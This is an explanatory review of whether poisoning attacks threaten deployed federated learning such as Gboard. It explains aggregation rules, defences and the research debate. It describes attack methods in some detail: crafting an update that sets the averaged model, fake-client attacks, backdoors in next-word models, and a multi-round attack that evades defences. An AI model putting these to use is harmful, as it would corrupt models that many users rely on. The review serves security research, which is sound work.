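# How realistic is the threat of poisoning to deployed federated learning?

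## Federated learning and how its clients can poison it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, who can be people with phones or organisations such as banks and drug companies. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which merges the changes into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google introduced the method and its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They were thinking of phones, which hold photographs and typed messages that make good training data but are private enough that a company may prefer not to collect them.

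The server never sees the data, so it has no direct way to check that a participant trained honestly. A participant who sends back a harmful change can spoil the model for everyone. Researchers call this poisoning and have published many such attacks, often assuming that the attacker controls a large share of the participants. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) calculated how many devices one such share would require. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so an attack that needs 25 percent of its participants needs 250 million phones.

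No single model draws on a billion phones, though, because Google trains separate Gboard models for different languages and regions. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimates that each of these training tasks draws on between 0.8 million and 16.6 million devices. A quarter of that is between 200,000 and about 4 million phones. That is still a lot of phones to take over, but the low end is more than a thousand times smaller than 250 million. Whether poisoning threatens deployed systems depends largely on how many participants an attacker could realistically control and how much damage a small number could do.

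### One round of training

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, its parameters. The Gboard language models have between 2.4 and 6.4 million of them. Training adjusts the parameters over many repetitions of the same cycle, called a round. A participating device or organisation is a client, and the change to the parameters that it computes in one round is its update. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey by some sixty researchers, divide the round into five steps:

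1. The server selects some of the clients that are available. A phone typically makes itself available only when it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current parameters and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data. The program nudges the parameters again and again in whatever direction reduces the model's errors on that data. The client's update is its new parameters minus the ones it downloaded.
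4. The server combines the updates by a formula, the aggregation rule.
5. The server adds the combined update to the shared model, and the next round begins.

The ordinary aggregation rule is the one McMahan and colleagues proposed, Federated Averaging or FedAvg, which amounts to plain averaging. Write $w_t$ for the shared parameters at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ for the set of selected clients, $\Delta_k$ for the update of client $k$ and $n_k$ for the number of training examples it holds. With $n$ as the total number of examples held by the selected clients, the server computes

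$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k .$$

Updates from clients with more data get more weight in the sum. If all clients hold the same amount of data, the sum is the mean of the updates. Some systems also multiply the sum by a constant, the server's learning rate, to make the steps larger or smaller.

The formula does not limit the size of an update. Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 2.00, and ten clients with equal amounts of data. Nine honest clients send the updates 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 and so on up to 0.14, which add up to 0.90. If the tenth client sends 0.10, the mean is 0.10 and the parameter rises to 2.10. If it sends −10.9 instead, the sum is −10, the mean is −1, and the parameter falls to 1.00. The attacker calculates −10.9 by multiplying the change it wants, −1, by ten and subtracting the other clients' total of 0.90. An attacker who cannot see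 the other updates cannot control the result this precisely, but can still do plenty of harm by sending a very large update.

### Phones and companies

How much one malicious client matters depends on how many other clients there are, and federated systems come in two very different sizes. Cross-device systems train on thousands to billions of consumer devices, only a small fraction of which join any given round. Avent and colleagues give 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds as typical. The server keeps no lasting record of most devices and may never select the same one twice while training a given model.

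Google's keyboard app, Gboard, is the best documented example of deployed federated learning. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes the app as one of the earliest adopters of the method at Google. Its federated models suggest the next word and re-rank candidate words as people type. In the configuration Xu and colleagues chose, each training round waits for updates from at least 6,500 phones, so a single phone contributes about 0.015 percent of the round's average. Training runs for several thousand rounds before release.

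Cross-silo systems link organisations, usually 2 to 100. The organisations know one another, their computers are nearly always available, and normally all of them take part in every round. In MELLODDY, a European project to predict how candidate drug molecules behave, the clients were ten pharmaceutical companies. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes how the platform combined the companies' contributions after each training step. The data covered about 20 million compounds and more than 40,000 laboratory tests, and the companies regarded it as a trade secret. They shared the lower part of the model, but each company kept its final layer private. That layer turned the shared part's output into predictions for the company's own tests. According to *MELLODDY* (2022), a preprint of the results, all ten companies ended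 up with better models than they could train alone. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes FAITE, a current federated learning pilot among five pharmaceutical companies for antibodies and other biologic drugs.

One dishonest company out of ten would be 10 percent of the clients, and it would take part in every round. For this reason, Avent and colleagues warn that an attacker with a single client may be insignificant in a cross-device system but have "enormous impact" in a cross-silo one. A percentage from the research literature therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of system it refers to, since 10 percent of even the smallest Gboard population is 80,000 phones.

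### What an attacker might want, and how it gets in

An untargeted attack tries to make the model worse at everything. Researchers measure its success by its attack impact, the number of percentage points by which the attack lowers the model's accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that even an impact of a few points would matter commercially and would be hard to notice, since an operator has no way of knowing how accurate the model would have been without the attack.

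A backdoor makes the model err on inputs the attacker has chosen while it works normally on the rest. Avent and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies pictures. The attacker might train it to label a green car as a bird whenever the picture contains a certain small mark, then add the mark to any picture it wants misread. The attacker could also train the model to label all green cars as birds, with no mark needed, and ordinary users would then trigger the error without knowing it. Some papers use "backdoor" only for attacks with a mark or other trigger and call the rest "targeted". Here the term covers both. The line between backdoors and untargeted attacks is not perfectly sharp, because a backdoor tied to a feature that nearly every input has would lower overall accuracy.

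Attacks also differ in what the attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker alters a client's training data but leaves the training software alone. The attacker might swap the labels on the examples, so that the phone computes a damaging update even though its software runs correctly. In model poisoning, the attacker also controls the software and sets the update directly to any values, as the tenth client did above. This lets the attacker reproduce any data poisoning attack by sending the same update. But model poisoning requires much more access. On a phone, the attacker has to break through the operating system's protections.

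An attacker can obtain clients in two ways. A compromised client is a genuine one, with a real user and real data, that the attacker has taken over in whole or in part. A fake client is one that the attacker created and enrolled, for example by running copies of Android in an emulator on its own computer. In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) presented what they describe as the first model poisoning attack to rely on fake clients alone. Such clients have no genuine data, so the attacker knows nothing about the system except the models that the server sends out. The malicious fraction is the share of all enrolled clients that the attacker controls, whether compromised or fake.

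### Limiting what one update can do

Most proposed defences replace plain averaging with a rule that a few extreme updates cannot shift far. The median and the trimmed mean both treat each parameter separately. The median uses the middle value among the clients, while the trimmed mean discards a set number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. In the example with ten clients, the median and a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end both come to 0.095, almost exactly the result the honest clients' updates would have produced alone. Multi-Krum compares whole updates. It repeatedly picks the update closest to its nearest neighbours, then averages the ones it has picked. Practitioners have long preferred it to Krum, the earlier rule it extends, which keeps only one update. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) say in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that they were the first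 to prove Multi-Krum robust.

All of these rules have to compare individual updates, so they are hard to combine with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that protects each client's data by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates. MELLODDY and two of the Gboard models used secure aggregation.

Norm bounding is simpler. The norm of an update, $\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$, is its length as a vector: the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The operator fixes a threshold $\tau$, and any update longer than that shrinks to length $\tau$ before averaging, with its direction unchanged:

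$$\Delta' = \Delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2}\right).$$

With a threshold of 0.2, the malicious −10.9 in the example becomes −0.2 and the average becomes 0.07. The attacker can still slow training but can no longer reverse it. Gboard's training already applies this formula, for a different reason. Google adds random noise to the model so that it does not memorise what any one person typed, and the amount of noise needed depends on how large a single update can be. In the algorithm that Xu and colleagues published, the phone scales its own update, so an attacker who fully controls the phone might be able to skip this step.

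Few operators seem to have gone beyond this. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen federated learning platforms and simulators from companies and universities. All fourteen offer plain averaging, but only three list a robust rule such as Krum. This may reflect negligence, or it may mean that the people who run these systems have not found the threat pressing.

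### Where the large fractions come from

The assumption that an attacker controls 20 to 50 percent of the clients came from distributed computing, not from an estimate of what attackers can do. Engineers in that field want a system to keep working when some of its machines fail. The hardest case is a Byzantine failure, in which a machine may do anything, including crash, return garbage, or send the most harmful message possible. To guarantee that the system can tolerate such failures, a designer assumes that up to $f$ of the $n$ machines are Byzantine and shows that the system still works whatever they do.

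Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, brought this model to the training of neural networks. They were thinking of machines that share the work of training one large model, and the causes of failure they mention include stalled processes and biased samples of data. Their first result is that a single Byzantine machine defeats plain averaging, and indeed any rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights. Suppose the server computes $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ from updates $V_1, \dots, V_n$, and the last machine wants the result to be some vector $U$. It sends

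$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\,U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}\,V_i ,$$

the other terms cancel, and the server obtains $U$. The −10.9 in the earlier example is this formula with every weight equal to one tenth. Blanchard and colleagues then offered Krum as a replacement and proved that, under certain conditions, it withstands $f$ Byzantine machines as long as $2f + 2 < n$, which is to say a little under half. Half is the limit for any rule, as *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) notes in its analysis of a Krum variant.

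This largely explains the percentages. If a defence is proven to tolerate almost half the machines being Byzantine, the natural test is to attack it with a fraction not far below that. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) also repeats the result about averaging for federated learning, stating that one compromised device is enough to set the averaged model arbitrarily. The mathematics is correct, but Blanchard and colleagues assumed that the same $n$ machines report in every round, that the honest ones all draw on the same pool of data, and that the Byzantine ones see everything the others send. A keyboard app with millions of users, who each type different things and seldom take part, meets none of these conditions. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that earlier work on untargeted attacks typically simulated 50 to 100 clients, all selected in every round.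 In 2019, Avent and colleagues had listed what fraction an attacker might plausibly compromise among their open problems.

Researchers have since given three answers. Shejwalkar and colleagues hold that deployed systems are already safe enough from untargeted attacks, because a realistic attacker controls so few clients that low-overhead defences, and often plain averaging alone, keep the model accurate. Cao and Gong reply that this understates the danger, because security concerns the worst case and an attacker can enrol fake clients far more cheaply than it can break into real phones. Chen and colleagues argue that risk should be measured for each deployment. In their experiments, idealised tests often overstated the risk, but under practical conditions the damage varied so much between datasets and between rounds that results from one setting are a poor guide to another.

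## The case that deployed systems are already safe enough

The sceptical position comes from a paper that Virat Shejwalkar, Amir Houmansadr, Peter Kairouz and Daniel Ramage published at the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr worked at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Kairouz and Ramage worked at Google, which runs Gboard, and Ramage also co-wrote one of the accounts of how Google trains Gboard's models. The two Google researchers knew far more than most researchers about how such a system works in practice, but their employer had an interest in finding it safe. That interest matters somewhat because parts of the argument rest on judgements about what an attacker could afford, and outsiders have few ways to check those judgements.

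The authors were also criticising their own earlier work. In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had published a strong model poisoning attack that assumes the attacker controls up to 25 percent of the clients. In his 2023 doctoral dissertation, *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning*, Shejwalkar explains that they used this figure because most robust aggregation rules were claimed to withstand it. He still thinks such tests are a fair way to check a theoretical guarantee, but he objects to treating them as evidence about systems in use.

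### Why an attack should be hard

The argument starts with the cost of taking over phones. An attacker could buy them for about $25 each and strip out the operating system's protections. It could instead pay for access to a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, or build its own by compromising a popular app or a software component that many apps share. The hijacked phones would then have to evade anti-malware scans and Android's checks for tampered devices. The attacker would also need engineers to keep its code working, because the app and its training programs change often.

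Shejwalkar and colleagues add that anyone with this much control over phones could profit from it more directly by stealing passwords, committing bank fraud or deploying ransomware. An insider at the company behind the app might reach a double-digit percentage of clients, but could probably control the server too, and would then not need malicious clients. The argument about profit is convincing for ordinary criminals but less so for a rival company that wants to make a competitor's product worse, which is the motive Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves suggest for untargeted attacks.

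All of this concerns genuine phones. The authors assume that a production system already has adequate protection against fake clients. They argue that if an attacker can run millions of fake accounts, the operator should improve its attestation, the check that a request comes from a genuine device running unmodified software, before deploying federated learning. This advice is sensible, but it is not evidence that operators have followed it.

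Random selection also hinders attackers when compromised clients are rare, because many rounds of a cross-device system then include none of them. This protection depends on the argument about cost, since random selection doesn't change the attacker's average share of a round and produces clean rounds only when that share is already tiny.

The attacker also faces a trade-off between the number of phones it controls and the damage each can do. Data poisoning needs less access than model poisoning, so an attacker could plausibly manage it on more phones, but each phone's own training program limits what the resulting update can contain. For example, if one step of a model outputs the larger of two numbers, $\max(x, y)$, a slight rise in $x$ either raises the output by the same amount or leaves it unchanged. The slope that the program calculates for this step is therefore 1 or 0, whatever data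 the attacker supplies. An attacker who uses model poisoning avoids this limit but can do so on far fewer phones.

Finally, the authors argue that simple defences stop most of the attacks that get through. They report that with norm bounding or another robust rule, accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point in most settings, even when attackers controlled 1 percent of clients. They also think contracts and the risk of prosecution make model poisoning unlikely in cross-silo systems.

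### From eight kinds of attacker to two

To decide which attacks deserve testing, Shejwalkar and colleagues sorted attackers by whether they control only a client's data or its update as well, whether they can see the current shared model, and whether they poison once before training begins or repeatedly during training. The researchers ruled out six of the eight resulting combinations.

Two of the six combine model poisoning with an attacker who cannot see the model. This combination is contradictory, because an attacker who has broken into the training software can read the model the phone has just downloaded.

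In three more cases, the attacker can see the model but poisons only the data, or poisons the updates only once. The server sends the current model only to the phones it selects. The model in training is separate from the one that makes predictions for the user, so an attacker learns nothing about it by typing on the keyboard and watching the suggestions. To see the model in most rounds, an attacker must have broken into many phones. According to the paper, such an attacker would instead use repeated model poisoning, the strongest attack available to it.

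The sixth is repeated data poisoning by an attacker who cannot see the model. Such an attacker cannot tell how training is going, and so has no basis for making a second batch of poisoned data better than the first.

That leaves two attackers the authors consider realistic: one who poisons data once, without seeing the model, and one who sees the model and poisons updates repeatedly. (The paper's text and its table of combinations use the labels T4 and T5 in opposite ways, so these descriptions are a safer guide than the labels.) A one-off attack can still affect many rounds, since the altered data may spoil a phone's update each time the server selects that phone, although the authors think the effect may fade quickly.

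This reasoning works for an attacker who treats all its clients alike. But an attacker could break into a few phones to study the model, then use what it learned to choose poisoned data for many others. The paper's experiments suggest this would help. One of its data poisoning attacks trains a stand-in for the shared model and gives each example the label to which the stand-in assigns the lowest probability. The attack did less damage when the attacker guessed the wrong architecture (the arrangement of the model's layers). Breaking into one selected phone is enough to learn the architecture, which normally stays the same throughout training. So data poisoning with some knowledge of the model seems more realistic than the paper suggests.

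### The limits they consider realistic

Shejwalkar and colleagues then used surveys and discussions among specialists to set limits on what each attacker could do. They compared those limits with the settings in earlier work on untargeted attacks.

| | Realistic, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues | Earlier work on untargeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| System and attack | Cross-device with either kind of poisoning; cross-silo with data poisoning only | Cross-silo with model poisoning |
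| Total clients | 1,000 to 10 billion (cross-device); 2 to 100 (cross-silo) | 50 to 100 |
| Clients selected per round | A small fraction (cross-device); all (cross-silo) | All |
| Malicious fraction | At most 0.1% for data poisoning; at most 0.01% for model poisoning | 20% to 50% |
| Examples held by an average honest client | 50 to 1,000 (cross-device) | 50 to 1,000 (cross-silo only) |
| Poisoned examples per malicious client | Up to 100 times the honest average | About the honest average |

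The earlier papers mostly used model poisoning, so their 20 to 50 percent should be compared with the 0.01 percent limit, which is 2,000 to 5,000 times lower. The authors allow malicious clients more data than the earlier papers did, up to 100 times as much as an honest client holds. The server cannot see how much data a phone has, and the main constraint is how much the phone can process during a round.

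The comparison also shows that much of the earlier work simulated systems more like a consortium of companies than a keyboard app. In such a consortium, the model poisoning in these experiments would require a fifth or more of the companies to attack the rest. This part of the criticism is valid even if the 0.01 percent limit is too low.

### The experiments

Data from real federated systems is private, so the study uses three public datasets. FEMNIST contains images of letters and digits handwritten by 3,400 people, and the study splits each person's images into ten parts to create more clients. CIFAR10 contains small colour photographs, and Purchase contains shoppers' records. The study divides all three datasets unevenly so that clients differ from one another, as they would in practice. The last two rows of the table below follow from the other figures.

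| | FEMNIST | CIFAR10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 62 | 10 | 100 |
| Clients | 34,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Clients selected per round | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Rounds | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Average examples per client | About 20 | 50 | About 37 |
| Clients in 0.01 percent | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The attacker had some advantages in these experiments. It knew the server's aggregation rule, and its clients could share their data and updates with one another. For data poisoning against plain averaging, each malicious client held 20,000 poisoned examples, or 50,000 for CIFAR10, which is at least five times the study's own limit. The experiments also tested two ways of choosing false labels, because the more damaging method varied by dataset.

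In other respects, the tests did not closely resemble Gboard. None involved predicting words, and FEMNIST and Purchase clients held fewer examples than the paper's own realistic range. Each round had 25 or 50 clients, whereas Gboard waits for at least 6,500. Gboard's larger rounds could favour the attacker, because selecting more clients per round in the tests made model poisoning against plain averaging more damaging. A larger round is more likely to include a compromised client.

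### The results for plain averaging

The introduction to the paper gives the following accuracies, each of them the best that the model reached in any round.

| | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Data poisoning lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Model poisoning, with a tenth as many compromised clients, lowered it by 10 points on FEMNIST, 3.7 on CIFAR10 and 9 on Purchase.

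Later in the paper, in the section on plain averaging, the authors report that model poisoning lowers accuracy on FEMNIST by about 2 points and data poisoning by about 5, from a starting accuracy of 82.3 percent. The two accounts differ on the size of both effects and on which attack is worse, and the authors do not comment on this. A mix-up of the two attacks would not explain the difference, because swapping them in one account would still leave a gap of 5 points for data poisoning.

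The starting accuracies do not match either. For Purchase, the figure is 85.4 percent in the introduction and 81.2 percent in the description of the experiments. If the lower figure were the right baseline for the results in the table, data poisoning would have improved the model by 4 points. The numbers probably come from different sets of runs. In the dissertation chapter based on the paper, Shejwalkar repeats the falls of about 2 and 5 points but leaves out the 73.4 percent. He may trust the smaller figures more, but he does not say so.

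The conflict matters because the paper concludes from these results that plain averaging is "highly robust". That would be an odd description of a system that loses 10 points to one client in 10,000. A loss of 2 points fits better, but is still hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation of why untargeted attacks deserve attention. There, it describes a FEMNIST model whose accuracy falls from 85 percent to between 78 and 82 percent, a drop of 3 to 7 points that it calls significant for a production system. Yet when reporting its own results, it treats falls of 2 and 5 points as very low.

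Shejwalkar and colleagues also say that their experiments directly contradict earlier claims that one malicious client can stop plain averaging from working. The contradiction is smaller than it sounds, because Blanchard and colleagues proved their result for a malicious machine that reports in every round. In the FEMNIST runs, the server made 25,000 selections in total, so 0.01 percent of clients would be selected only two or three times during training. Shejwalkar and colleagues also observe that once the server selects a single client that is poisoning its update, plain averaging learns nothing further. The new finding from the experiments is that the server of a large system may seldom select such a client.

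An early version of the paper claims in its abstract that federated learning is highly robust in practice "even without any defenses". The symposium version changes this to "even when using simple, low-cost defenses". It keeps the stronger claim about plain averaging in its introduction, but the abstract's newer wording fits the evidence better.

### What 0.01 percent of 1,000 clients means

Another difficulty with the model poisoning results is that 0.01 percent of the 1,000 CIFAR10 clients is a tenth of a client, and for Purchase it is half a client. The appendix on the experimental setup lists the number of clients, the rounds and the training settings, but does not explain how a fraction of a client was simulated. Shejwalkar's dissertation does not explain it either, although its graphs for all three datasets begin at 0.01 percent.

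The experiment may have used one compromised client, rounding up. In that case the true malicious fraction for CIFAR10 was 0.1 percent, ten times the stated figure, and the model was more robust than reported because it faced a stronger attack. Or each selected client may have had a 0.01 percent chance of being malicious, which would produce the right fraction on average without a fixed set of attackers. Over 1,000 rounds of CIFAR10 training with 25 clients each, one compromised client would take part about 25 times, while the random method would produce only two or three malicious updates. Rounding down would mean no attack at all, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 3.7 points.

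Only FEMNIST has enough clients for 0.01 percent of them to amount to at least one attacker (three or four), and it is also the dataset for which the paper gives two conflicting results. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how plain averaging copes with model poisoning at the fraction the authors consider realistic. They are better evidence about robust rules, where the reported losses stay below 1 point in most settings even when 1 percent of clients are attackers (10 for CIFAR10, 50 for Purchase and 340 for FEMNIST).

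### Why they studied untargeted attacks

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks because these affect nearly all users and inputs, and operators would struggle to notice them. Their third reason was that nobody had studied these attacks under production conditions, even though they are harder to carry out than other kinds of poisoning.

The last of these is a good reason for researchers to study the problem, but it does not suggest that the attacks are more dangerous. If untargeted attacks are harder, a sensible attacker might prefer another kind. The paper itself provides evidence for this, noting that flipping labels, the simplest form of data poisoning, has no effect on overall accuracy even in an undefended system but can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences. It also cites a backdoor that worked more than 90 percent of the time in a model that predicts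 the next word, as Gboard's models do.

The sceptical paper measures harm by overall accuracy, which would not reveal a backdoor attack. In another chapter of the dissertation, Shejwalkar tested backdoors on CIFAR10 with 1,000 clients, starting from a model already 80 percent accurate. The attackers trained the model to label pictures with vertically striped walls in the background as birds. With 2 percent of clients malicious and plain averaging, the model finished with 84.4 percent accuracy on ordinary pictures, and the backdoor worked 82.7 percent of the time on average.

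Two percent is still 20 times the fraction that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning, so the test does not show that a deployed system is vulnerable to backdoors. Their own experiments do not rule out that vulnerability, however. Shejwalkar writes in the dissertation that targeted and backdoor attacks could make a model useless for a minority of its users, and that some backdoors might allow unauthorised access to an application.

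## The case that the danger is being understated

### One unlucky round

Cao and Gong accept that an attacker will probably control only a tiny share of genuine phones, but they argue that plain averaging is not robust even then. Random selection may keep a compromised phone out of most rounds, and honest updates may repair the damage after a round that includes one. But if the server selects the phone near the end of training, there is no time for repair and the operator ends up with a bad model. They concede that this is improbable, yet they think it disproves the claim of robustness because they take security to mean worst-case performance.

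When Shejwalkar and colleagues attack plain averaging, they multiply the malicious update by an enormous number, such as $10^{20}$. A malicious client sending an update that large would ruin the model if it were selected in even one round.

The sceptics score each training run by its best round, which hides this danger because a model that climbs to 83 percent and then collapses still counts as 83 percent. Cao and Gong measure the finished model instead. The sceptics' method makes sense for an operator who regularly saves copies of the model and tests them before release. They would notice a collapse and go back to an earlier copy, losing some training time. A late fall of 2 or 3 points would be much harder to spot, so a careful attacker might prefer it.

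Shejwalkar and colleagues reply more generally that conclusions from worst-case analyses do not apply to production systems. The strength of that reply depends on what an operator should mean by "robust".

### Three standards of robustness

Suppose a system has 10 million phones, an attacker controls one of them, and the server selects 1,000 at random in each round. Suppose also that honest updates repair any damage within ten rounds. The attack then affects the finished model only if the server selects the attacker's phone in one of the last ten rounds, which has a probability of about 10 × 1,000 / 10,000,000, or 0.1 percent. If that happens, the model loses 80 points of accuracy.

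Write $L$ for the number of points the finished model loses when the attacker sends the most harmful updates it can. $L$ depends on chance, because the server selects clients at random. If the operator can tolerate a loss of 1 point, it could set any of three standards:

| Standard | Condition | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack can ever succeed | $L \le 1$ for every possible selection of clients | $L$ can be 80 | Fails |
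| The expected loss is small | $\mathbb{E}[L] \le 1$ | 0.001 × 80 = 0.08 | Passes |
| The loss is small with a stated high probability | $P(L \le 1) \ge 0.99$ | About 0.999 | Passes |

A system can also meet the standard for expected loss and still fail the one for probability. A 5 percent chance of losing 10 points is an expected loss of only 0.5 points, but the operator can be just 95 percent sure of avoiding serious damage.

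The two passes in the table depend on the attacker having a single phone. An attacker with 1,000 phones controls 0.01 percent of the total, which is within the sceptics' own limit for model poisoning. The server then has about a 63 percent chance of selecting at least one of those phones in the last ten rounds. The expected loss is about 50 points, and the system fails all three standards. So critics of plain averaging don't always need to appeal to the worst case.

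Neither Cao and Gong nor Shejwalkar and colleagues report how often training ends badly. Cao and Gong state the worst-case standard, but they measure expected loss by running each attack 20 times with different random choices and reporting the average. Shejwalkar and colleagues also come closest to using expected loss, since they judge a system by the accuracy it reaches in their runs and attach no probability to a bad outcome.

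The worst-case standard, taken literally, would rule out most ordinary security. An attacker could guess a 128-bit encryption key on the first try, and cryptographers accept this because the probability is about 1 in $3 \times 10^{38}$. They make strict assumptions about everything the attacker controls and rely on probability only for the key, which the defender picks at random. Expected loss is more useful for deciding how much to spend. For example, a bank may tolerate some card fraud if preventing it would cost more than the fraud.

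An operator can combine these approaches. It should assume that malicious clients send the worst possible updates, because the attacker chooses those. It can treat client selection as random, because the server does the selecting, provided that the attacker cannot make its phones more likely to be selected. The risk of a ruined model also has to be low enough for the number of models the operator trains. If the risk is 0.1 percent per model, an operator that trains 100 models has about a 10 percent chance that at least one will be ruined.

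Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, make a similar case about a different problem, in which small changes to an input cause a trained model to make errors. Training against the worst possible change makes models less accurate on ordinary inputs, and they argue that a few rare changes cause much of this drop. They instead require the model to withstand most changes, an approach with a long history in operations research and control theory. Their argument applies less well to attackers, who can look for the rare changes that work. Probabilistic reasoning is better suited to the random selection of clients, because the attacker doesn't control which clients are selected.

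Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) use probability this way in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. Their co-author Rachid Guerraoui also co-wrote the 2017 proof that a single Byzantine machine defeats plain averaging. In the 2024 paper, they assume malicious clients can send anything and calculate how many clients the server must select per round so that, with a chosen probability, no round contains more malicious clients than its aggregation rule can handle. By their formula, if 1 percent of all clients are malicious, selecting 80 per round gives at least a 99 percent chance that none of 1,000 rounds contains more than eight malicious clients.

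The server would still need a rule that is robust to eight malicious clients out of 80. Shejwalkar and colleagues had said that guarantees for systems that select only a small fraction of their clients were an open problem.

### Systems without Google's protections

The sceptics' estimates of an attack's cost assume modern phones, Android's checks for tampered devices and a capable operator. Houmansadr, one of the four sceptics, later co-wrote *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024), which considers systems without these protections. The paper accepts that attackers cannot add large numbers of fake clients to Gboard or to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, but suggests that apps built on third-party code may be vulnerable and that attackers could cheaply hijack cameras and wifi routers.

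Their main example is a set of traffic cameras that train a shared model to predict traffic. They assume that control of a hijacked device costs $1 and that only one hijacked device in 100 runs the target application. An attacker who wants 100 genuine clients must therefore buy 10,000 devices for $10,000. The attacker could instead install the application on any 100 devices for $100, but those would have no genuine data. A mixture of three genuine clients and 97 fake ones costs $300, and the attacker can use the data from the three to generate realistic data for the others.

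Mozaffari and colleagues simulated these attacks on CIFAR10 with 1,000 clients, median aggregation, and 20 percent of the clients malicious. An attacker with 200 compromised clients, at a cost of $20,000, reduced accuracy to 10.6 percent, about the same as random guessing. An attacker with one compromised client and 249 fake ones reduced it to 13.3 percent for $250.

The traffic cameras are a hypothetical scenario and the prices are assumptions, so the dollar figures are weak evidence. The effect of population size is more certain. To control 20 percent of a system's clients, an attacker needs one fake client for every four genuine ones. That is 1,250 fake clients for an app with 5,000 users, but 200,000 for the smallest Gboard population.

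The sceptics' 0.01 percent limit for model poisoning also doesn't work for small systems, since a single compromised device exceeds it when there are fewer than 10,000 clients.

This helps to explain an apparent contradiction in Houmansadr's work. He and the other sceptics had called plain averaging highly robust in production, but he, Mozaffari and their colleagues leave it out of their tests because one malicious client can reduce the model to guessing. In their CIFAR10 simulation, the server selects 25 of about 1,000 clients in each of 2,000 rounds, so it would select any given client about 50 times. In a system with millions of phones, the server might never select a given phone.

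The sceptics concede that poisoning is a danger to weakly protected systems when they advise improving device checks before deploying federated learning. A maker of cheap cameras may be unable to verify its devices. A small developer may rely on a ready-made platform, and most of those that Chen and colleagues list have no robust aggregation rule. It is hard to know how many such systems exist, because the best documented deployments are large and well funded.

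### Attacks that leave overall accuracy alone

The sceptics excluded backdoors, which may be the attacks that need the fewest clients. An untargeted attack has to outweigh the updates from all the honest clients. A backdoor tied to an unusual input has much less to outweigh, because few honest clients have relevant data. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Bhagoji and colleagues in which a single attacker made a model trained with plain averaging misclassify one chosen example every time.

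None of the three standards would detect such an attack if $L$ measures overall accuracy. A backdoor that affects one input in a million could pass even the worst-case standard. To catch it, the operator would have to measure errors on the inputs the attacker cares about, but the operator usually doesn't know which inputs those are.

The sceptics' reply, that untargeted attacks affect nearly all users, doesn't support a general claim that deployed systems are safe from poisoning. A stronger argument for their side is that some backdoors require someone to add a trigger to the input, which is hard to do on another person's keyboard.

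Many of the critics, including Cao and Gong and Mozaffari and colleagues, left a gap in their evidence by testing only untargeted attacks. Cao and Gong do suggest that their method could be extended to backdoors. Their fake clients pull the shared model towards a model the attacker chose for its poor accuracy, and the attacker could instead choose one that contains a backdoor.

### Better attacks

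Even a thorough test against today's attacks cannot rule out better ones. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) found that earlier attacks often pushed a parameter up in one round and down in the next, so the pushes partly cancelled out. In the attack Gong had designed earlier with Cao, more than 35 percent of the parameters changed direction from each round to the next.

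Xie and colleagues designed an attack that avoids this. The attacker randomly chooses whether to push each parameter up or down, and keeps to that choice in every round. If the shared model isn't moving in the chosen directions, the attacker infers that a defence is filtering out its updates and makes them smaller. Xie and colleagues report that the attack broke eight defences. They then built a defence that looks for clients that always push the same way, and got past it by reversing a small random share of the directions in each round.

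This could weaken norm bounding in particular, which limits the size of each update but doesn't stop small changes from adding up. Shejwalkar and colleagues had considered this kind of slow poisoning. They designed stronger attacks than earlier researchers had used and ran training for 5,000 rounds with 0.1 percent of clients poisoning their updates. Models protected by Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean lost no accuracy, while those protected by norm bounding lost less than 5 points. But their attack calculates a new direction in every round, so the test doesn't cover Xie and colleagues' later improvement.

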